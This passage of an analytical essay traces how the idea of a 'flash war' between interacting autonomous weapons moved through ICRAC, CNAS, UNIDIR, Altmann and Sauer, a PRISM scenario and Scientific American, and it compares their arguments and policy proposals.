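The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) put more weight on the subject. It prepared a memorandum for delegates, *LAWS: Ten Problems for Global Security* (2015). In a statement to the meeting, ICRAC (2015) warned about swarms, which are large groups of weapons that coordinate with one another. It feared that swarms able to attack many military targets at once would set off an arms race and destabilize the world "up to and including the nuclear domain". That warning is more about deliberate attacks and competition than about machines escalating by accident. But Mark Gubrud, who gave ICRAC's opening statement that week, had stressed accidental escalation at Scharre's roundtable.

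Scharre brought the phrase itself to Geneva a year later, at the third meeting, which ran from 11 to 15 April 2016. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) counted 94 countries there, which it called unusually many for an informal meeting of experts. On the first day, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held a lunchtime side event, where Scharre gave a talk titled "Flash War: Autonomous weapons and strategic stability". In its invitation, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), UNIDIR complained that people had discussed only the legal and ethical risks of weapons that work as intended.

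John Borrie spoke at the same event. In his slides, *Unintentional risks* (Borrie, 2016), he asked how autonomous weapons might endanger people by behaving in ways nobody intended, and whether anyone had mapped these risks systematically. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, who attended an expert meeting UNIDIR convened that month, also drew on Perrow. In IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, he listed normal accidents among the reasons complex systems fail, and warned that even a low-risk autonomous weapon would occasionally kill noncombatants.

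Side events were optional for diplomats and had no formal role in their talks. Later in 2016, UNIDIR noted that several expert panelists at the April meeting had alluded to unintended risks, but it thought the CCW had not yet seriously addressed them. When the Group of Governmental Experts met in November 2017, Scharre (2017) asked countries to study the "legal, moral, operational, and strategic rationale" for human involvement, which he thought mattered more than the exact term they chose for human control. These meetings are good evidence that outside experts brought the idea to Geneva, but weak evidence that governments adopted it.

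### UNIDIR's paper on accidents

The April 2016 discussions contributed to UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). Scharre and Borrie both attended the expert meeting that informed it. The paper cites Scharre's "Flash War" talk twice and recommends his CNAS report as a thorough analysis. Scharre had drawn on Borrie's earlier work, so each influenced the other.

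The paper also gives the phrase a slightly different meaning. Its diagram of possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons includes "inadvertent interactions ('flash war')", along with hacking, spoofing and jamming. Scharre uses "flash war" for a possible result of such interactions, but in the diagram it means the interactions themselves, whether or not a war follows.

UNIDIR drew more on the accident theory than on the phrase "flash war". It listed the same possible outcomes that Scharre had used since July 2014: fratricide, civilian casualties and unintended escalation. It added the problems of machine learning, in which software develops its own rules from examples, to Perrow's account of complex systems. Engineers could not fully explain those rules or prove how the software would behave. Google had already tested its self-driving cars for more than two million kilometers on real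 roads and still wanted considerably more testing. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine equivalent testing for weapons.

It gave the example of a weapon allowed to attack any unidentified moving vehicle in an area. If an ambulance or a bus full of civilians then arrived, the weapon might not detect that its surroundings no longer matched those it was trained for, a problem AI researchers call distributional shift.

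UNIDIR disagreed with Scharre about the remedy. He wanted people and machines to work together, with the person as a fail-safe. UNIDIR replied that automation often makes the operator's job harder, because the operator must follow what the machine is doing and guess what it will do next. Adding safeguards can also make a system more complicated and create new ways for it to fail. A commander might even prefer radio silence, which hides a weapon from the enemy, to a link that lets someone monitor it. Operators could become scapegoats for machines they had no real chance of controlling.

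This is a serious challenge to Scharre's remedy because it comes from people who accepted most of his diagnosis. But UNIDIR relied largely on experience with systems such as aircraft autopilots, and did not compare accident rates with and without human supervision. Its examples show that a supervisor can fail, but not that a weapon would be safer without one, which UNIDIR did not claim.

### Altmann and Sauer's escalation argument

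Two German members of ICRAC, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, developed the argument about interacting weapons in more detail. They published a short version, *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on “killer robots”*, the week before the April 2016 meeting. In it, they compared fighting between swarms to unforeseen interactions in the stock market. In 2017, they published a longer version, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, in the journal *Survival*, arguing that autonomous weapons would cause both arms races and unstable crises.

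The arms race arises because the technology spreads easily. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and a large state program, but autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy or steal. Much of the hardware is civilian. The price of lidar, the laser sensor that self-driving cars use to map their surroundings, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The number of countries with armed drones had risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. Altmann and Sauer expected other countries to follow quickly if one leading power deployed autonomous weapons.

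Arms control specialists then imagined a severe crisis in which two hostile swarms operate close together and either could destroy the other within seconds. A swarm that waits for a person's permission to fire may be destroyed before the answer comes, so each side has a reason to let software fire at the first sign of an attack. Cold War strategists called this pressure "use them or lose them".

The sign may be false. A sensor might mistake sunlight for a rocket's flame, the other swarm might turn suddenly, or the software might malfunction. Once the first swarm fires, the other is really under attack and fires back. Neither government could have tested this encounter beforehand.

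Altmann and Sauer pointed to the Amazon price spiral and the flash crash to show that this was more than theory. They also compared the swarms with Cold War warning systems, which had given several false alarms. At that time, people had 10 to 30 minutes before a ballistic missile would land, or hours before bombers would arrive, and Moscow and Washington had a hotline. Swarms would take away most of that time. Like Scharre, they noted that war has no referee who can call a halt.

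Scharre's argument doesn't explain why commanders, who like to keep control of their weapons, would allow an automatic reply. Altmann and Sauer suggest that commanders might fear losing the weapons before they can use them.

How strong that fear should be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is real, *L* the harm from losing the swarm, and *W* the harm from starting a war by mistake. The expected harm is *p* × *L* from waiting and (1 − *p*) × *W* from firing. Firing is better only if *p* is greater than *W* ÷ (*W* + *L*). If an accidental war would be ten times as bad as losing the swarm, the software should hold its fire unless it is at least 91 percent sure the warning is real.

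That is a problem for Altmann and Sauer, who also expected many swarms to be cheap and disposable. They cited an American test of 103 small Perdix drones in October 2016. A government loses less by waiting if its swarm is cheap. The pressure to fire is much greater if the swarm protects something valuable, such as an aircraft carrier, or if its programmers think only about winning the fight and ignore the harm a war would cause.

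Cheap swarms could also make a deliberate attack more attractive, because they would put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk and could overwhelm a defense from several directions at once. Altmann and Sauer thought this would give a government a strong incentive to strike first. They also thought swarms might threaten nuclear missiles, command posts or submarines. Even if such an attack had little chance of success, the possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. Fear of a deliberate first strike could make leaders more willing to hand decisions to machines, although a war that began with such a strike would not itself be a flash war.

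Arms control specialists limited the claim to conflicts in which both sides have swarms, because the exchange between swarms would not happen against an opponent without autonomous weapons.

The financial examples support the argument less well than Altmann and Sauer suggested. They described the flash crash as a New York Stock Exchange event that circuit breakers stopped, but the trading pause that steadied prices happened in Chicago. More importantly, neither the crash nor the Amazon price spiral shows that a swarm's programmers would let it open fire based on weak evidence.

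Altmann and Sauer never used the phrase "flash war". They cited Scharre on fratricide and on combat between swarms. But the few earlier studies of stability they listed included several by Altmann himself, going back to a 2004 article with Gubrud, so they did not need CNAS to discover the problem.

### One risk, several policies

Sauer (2016) had used the argument in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, published in Arms Control Today in October 2016, two months before CCW members were to decide whether to set up the expert group. He treated fratricide and escalation as separate dangers, citing Scharre's report for fratricide and his own post with Altmann for escalation. He then added the familiar objections about civilians, accountability and human dignity, and called for a ban.

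The security argument helped the campaign for a ban because, like Scharre's focus on safety, it could appeal to officers who rejected the moral case. It would also still apply if the technology improved. A weapon that could tell a soldier from a civilian would weaken the legal objection, but two such weapons could still start a war that neither government wanted.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosts Scharre's 2016 report on its website and lists Altmann and Sauer's article. Scharre's report does not fit the campaign's position well. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign, rejected his assumption that the weapons could obey the law, and he asked for shared norms while leaving the question of a ban open. The campaign could still use his account of the danger without accepting that assumption or his policy.

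CNAS kept to the middle position in Geneva. Before the 2016 meeting, CNAS (2016) urged governments to develop their thinking to protect both strategic stability and humanitarian considerations. UNIDIR set out a wider range of options. Governments could prohibit the weapons or suspend their development until someone proved them safe, although UNIDIR thought the prospects for this were dim. They could also agree on technical standards, or at least include accidents in their discussions.

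Altmann and Sauer considered three alternatives to a ban and rejected them all:

- A temporary moratorium would be too easy to break, because so much of the technology is civilian.
- A code of conduct based on existing law would do nothing about escalation.
- An agreement among the leading powers could keep swarms apart and protect nuclear weapons from them, but countries would lose too much military capability to accept it.

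The last alternative is close to Scharre's "rules of the road" and deals most directly with the danger they described. Their objection to it also applies to a ban, which would deprive the same countries of even more capability. They hoped a ban would make up for this by also meeting the legal and moral objections to the weapons. That might persuade a government troubled by those objections, but probably not one that wants the weapons for a possible war.

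To check compliance with a ban, they favored a "glass box" in each weapon, which Gubrud and Altmann had proposed in 2013. The weapon's owner would keep a record of the sensor data and human commands before each attack. The box would store the time and a hash, a short code calculated from the record. If the owner later altered the record, it would no longer match the code. Inspectors could check the record against the code and judge whether a person had ordered a suspicious attack. The box would discourage cheating and might help settle a dispute after an accident, but it could not interrupt an exchange of attacks already under way.

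The number of countries supporting a ban grew during these years. Sauer counted 14 in October 2016, and he and Altmann counted 19 by April 2017. Other writers counted 26 in 2018 and 30 in early 2020. These governments also had legal and moral reasons, so the increase does not show that the security argument persuaded anyone. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) still combined the two kinds of reason, arguing that the strategic and ethical risks together outweighed the military benefits, so governments had to regulate the weapons.

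### A flash war with people in charge

In 2018, the year Leys published his crisis scenarios, three American officers gave "flash war" a new meaning in PRISM, a journal of the US National Defense University. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) opens with a fictional war between the United States and China on 17 May 2024. In this scenario, neither country had deployed fully autonomous weapons, but each had an AI system that analyzed intelligence and advised the country's leaders. Neither system could order a lethal attack, but China had allowed its system to begin non-lethal preparations, such as moving supplies and repositioning satellites, without human approval.

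In the scenario, a Vietnamese fishing boat collides at 4:35 a.m. with a Chinese vessel carrying secret weapons equipment, and the Chinese vessel sinks. China's automatic preparations begin, and by 4:47 the American system has reported them. It later recommends a show of force, which American leaders approve at 5:15. The Chinese system classifies this as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first. Chinese leaders agree at 5:20. Seven seconds later, the American system reports that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike. By 6:24 the fighting is over and millions are dead.

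A person approved every attack in the story, so a human was always officially in the loop. The automation still drove the escalation, because each country's system treated the other's preparations as a threat. The officers compared the leaders to drivers who follow a map application without knowing how it chose the route. Jamais Cascio had feared much the same thing in 2015.

The story is an imagined warning, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such a war is. Its plot requires both systems to misjudge the other side and both governments to accept terrible advice within minutes. But it gives heads of government a problem that weapon operators also face. Their approval adds little protection if the machine recommending the attack also supplies the information they use to judge it.

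Price and colleagues credited the phrase "flash war" to a 2017 UNIDIR primer and took it to mean a shorter time between decision and action. They cited nothing by Scharre or Velez-Green. Scharre had given his "Flash War" talk at a UNIDIR event, so the phrase probably reached them indirectly from CNAS, without credit to its source and with some of its meaning lost.

They thought it "unthinkable" for the United States to leave this technology to China and Russia. Instead of a ban, they wanted the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that advises on strategy, and to add guidance for systems likely to interact with other autonomous systems. They suggested that countries might agree to forbid such AI from recommending strategic attacks, or program it to build in delays and advise leaders to contact the other side. A delay would have helped in their story, but each government would have had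 to trust that the other's system was also programmed to delay.

### Newspapers and magazines

The New York Times covered Scharre's report on 28 February 2016. *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons* (Markoff, 2016) led with the argument that such weapons might be uncontrollable in the real world because of design failures, hacking and manipulation by an enemy. It did not open with the danger of a war between two countries' machines. The article also mentioned Scharre's part in shaping Pentagon policy.

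Four years later, in February 2020, Scientific American gave the other danger much more space in *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. Its author, Noel Sharkey, was a British roboticist who had helped found ICRAC in 2009. He criticized the Pentagon's 2012 directive for overlooking what happens when rival autonomous weapons meet. Like the CNAS writers, he blamed military secrecy for making such encounters unpredictable. He used the Amazon price spiral as his example but mentioned neither CNAS nor "flash war". Sharkey had probably been making a similar argument for some time, since UNIDIR's 2016 paper cites both Scharre's talk and a television interview Sharkey gave in May 2015.

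Sharkey imagined an accident on Russia's border with Europe in 2040. A sensor fault leads an autonomous Russian tank to shoot down an airliner, and the other tanks advance. NATO's autonomous weapons respond in less than ten seconds. Within three minutes hundreds of jets are fighting, and jamming has cut every link to the weapons. After 22 minutes the tanks are "fast approaching" six capitals, including Helsinki and Kyiv, and nobody can explain how the war began.

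The story clearly illustrates a flash war, but its ground battle moves implausibly fast. Helsinki is about 100 miles from the Russian border, and a tank traveling at 45 miles an hour would cover about 16 miles in 22 minutes. Russia would also have had to give its tanks permission to invade a neighbor without orders. The timing of the air battle is more plausible, but that battle also requires both governments to have delegated the decision to start a major war.

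The table sorts these texts by what they have in common with the CNAS work.

| Text | Phrase "flash war" | Financial comparison | Accident theory | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDIR, 2016 | In a diagram | Flash crashes | Central to the argument | Several options, including a ban |
| Sauer, 2016 | No | Trading programs | Fratricide only | Ban |
| Altmann and Sauer, 2017 | No | Flash crash and Amazon | Brief mention of normal accidents | Ban |
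| Price and colleagues, 2018 | Yes, with a new meaning | Flash crashes | No | Develop the technology, with limits |
| Scientific American, 2020 | No | Amazon | No | Ban |

The three texts that call outright for a ban don't use the phrase "flash war", even though they describe machines escalating against one another more precisely than the PRISM story does. ICRAC members wrote all three, and the group had its own tradition of writing about stability. They may also have seen little value in a name that recalls the flash crash, because regulators responded to the crash with better circuit breakers rather than a ban on automated trading.
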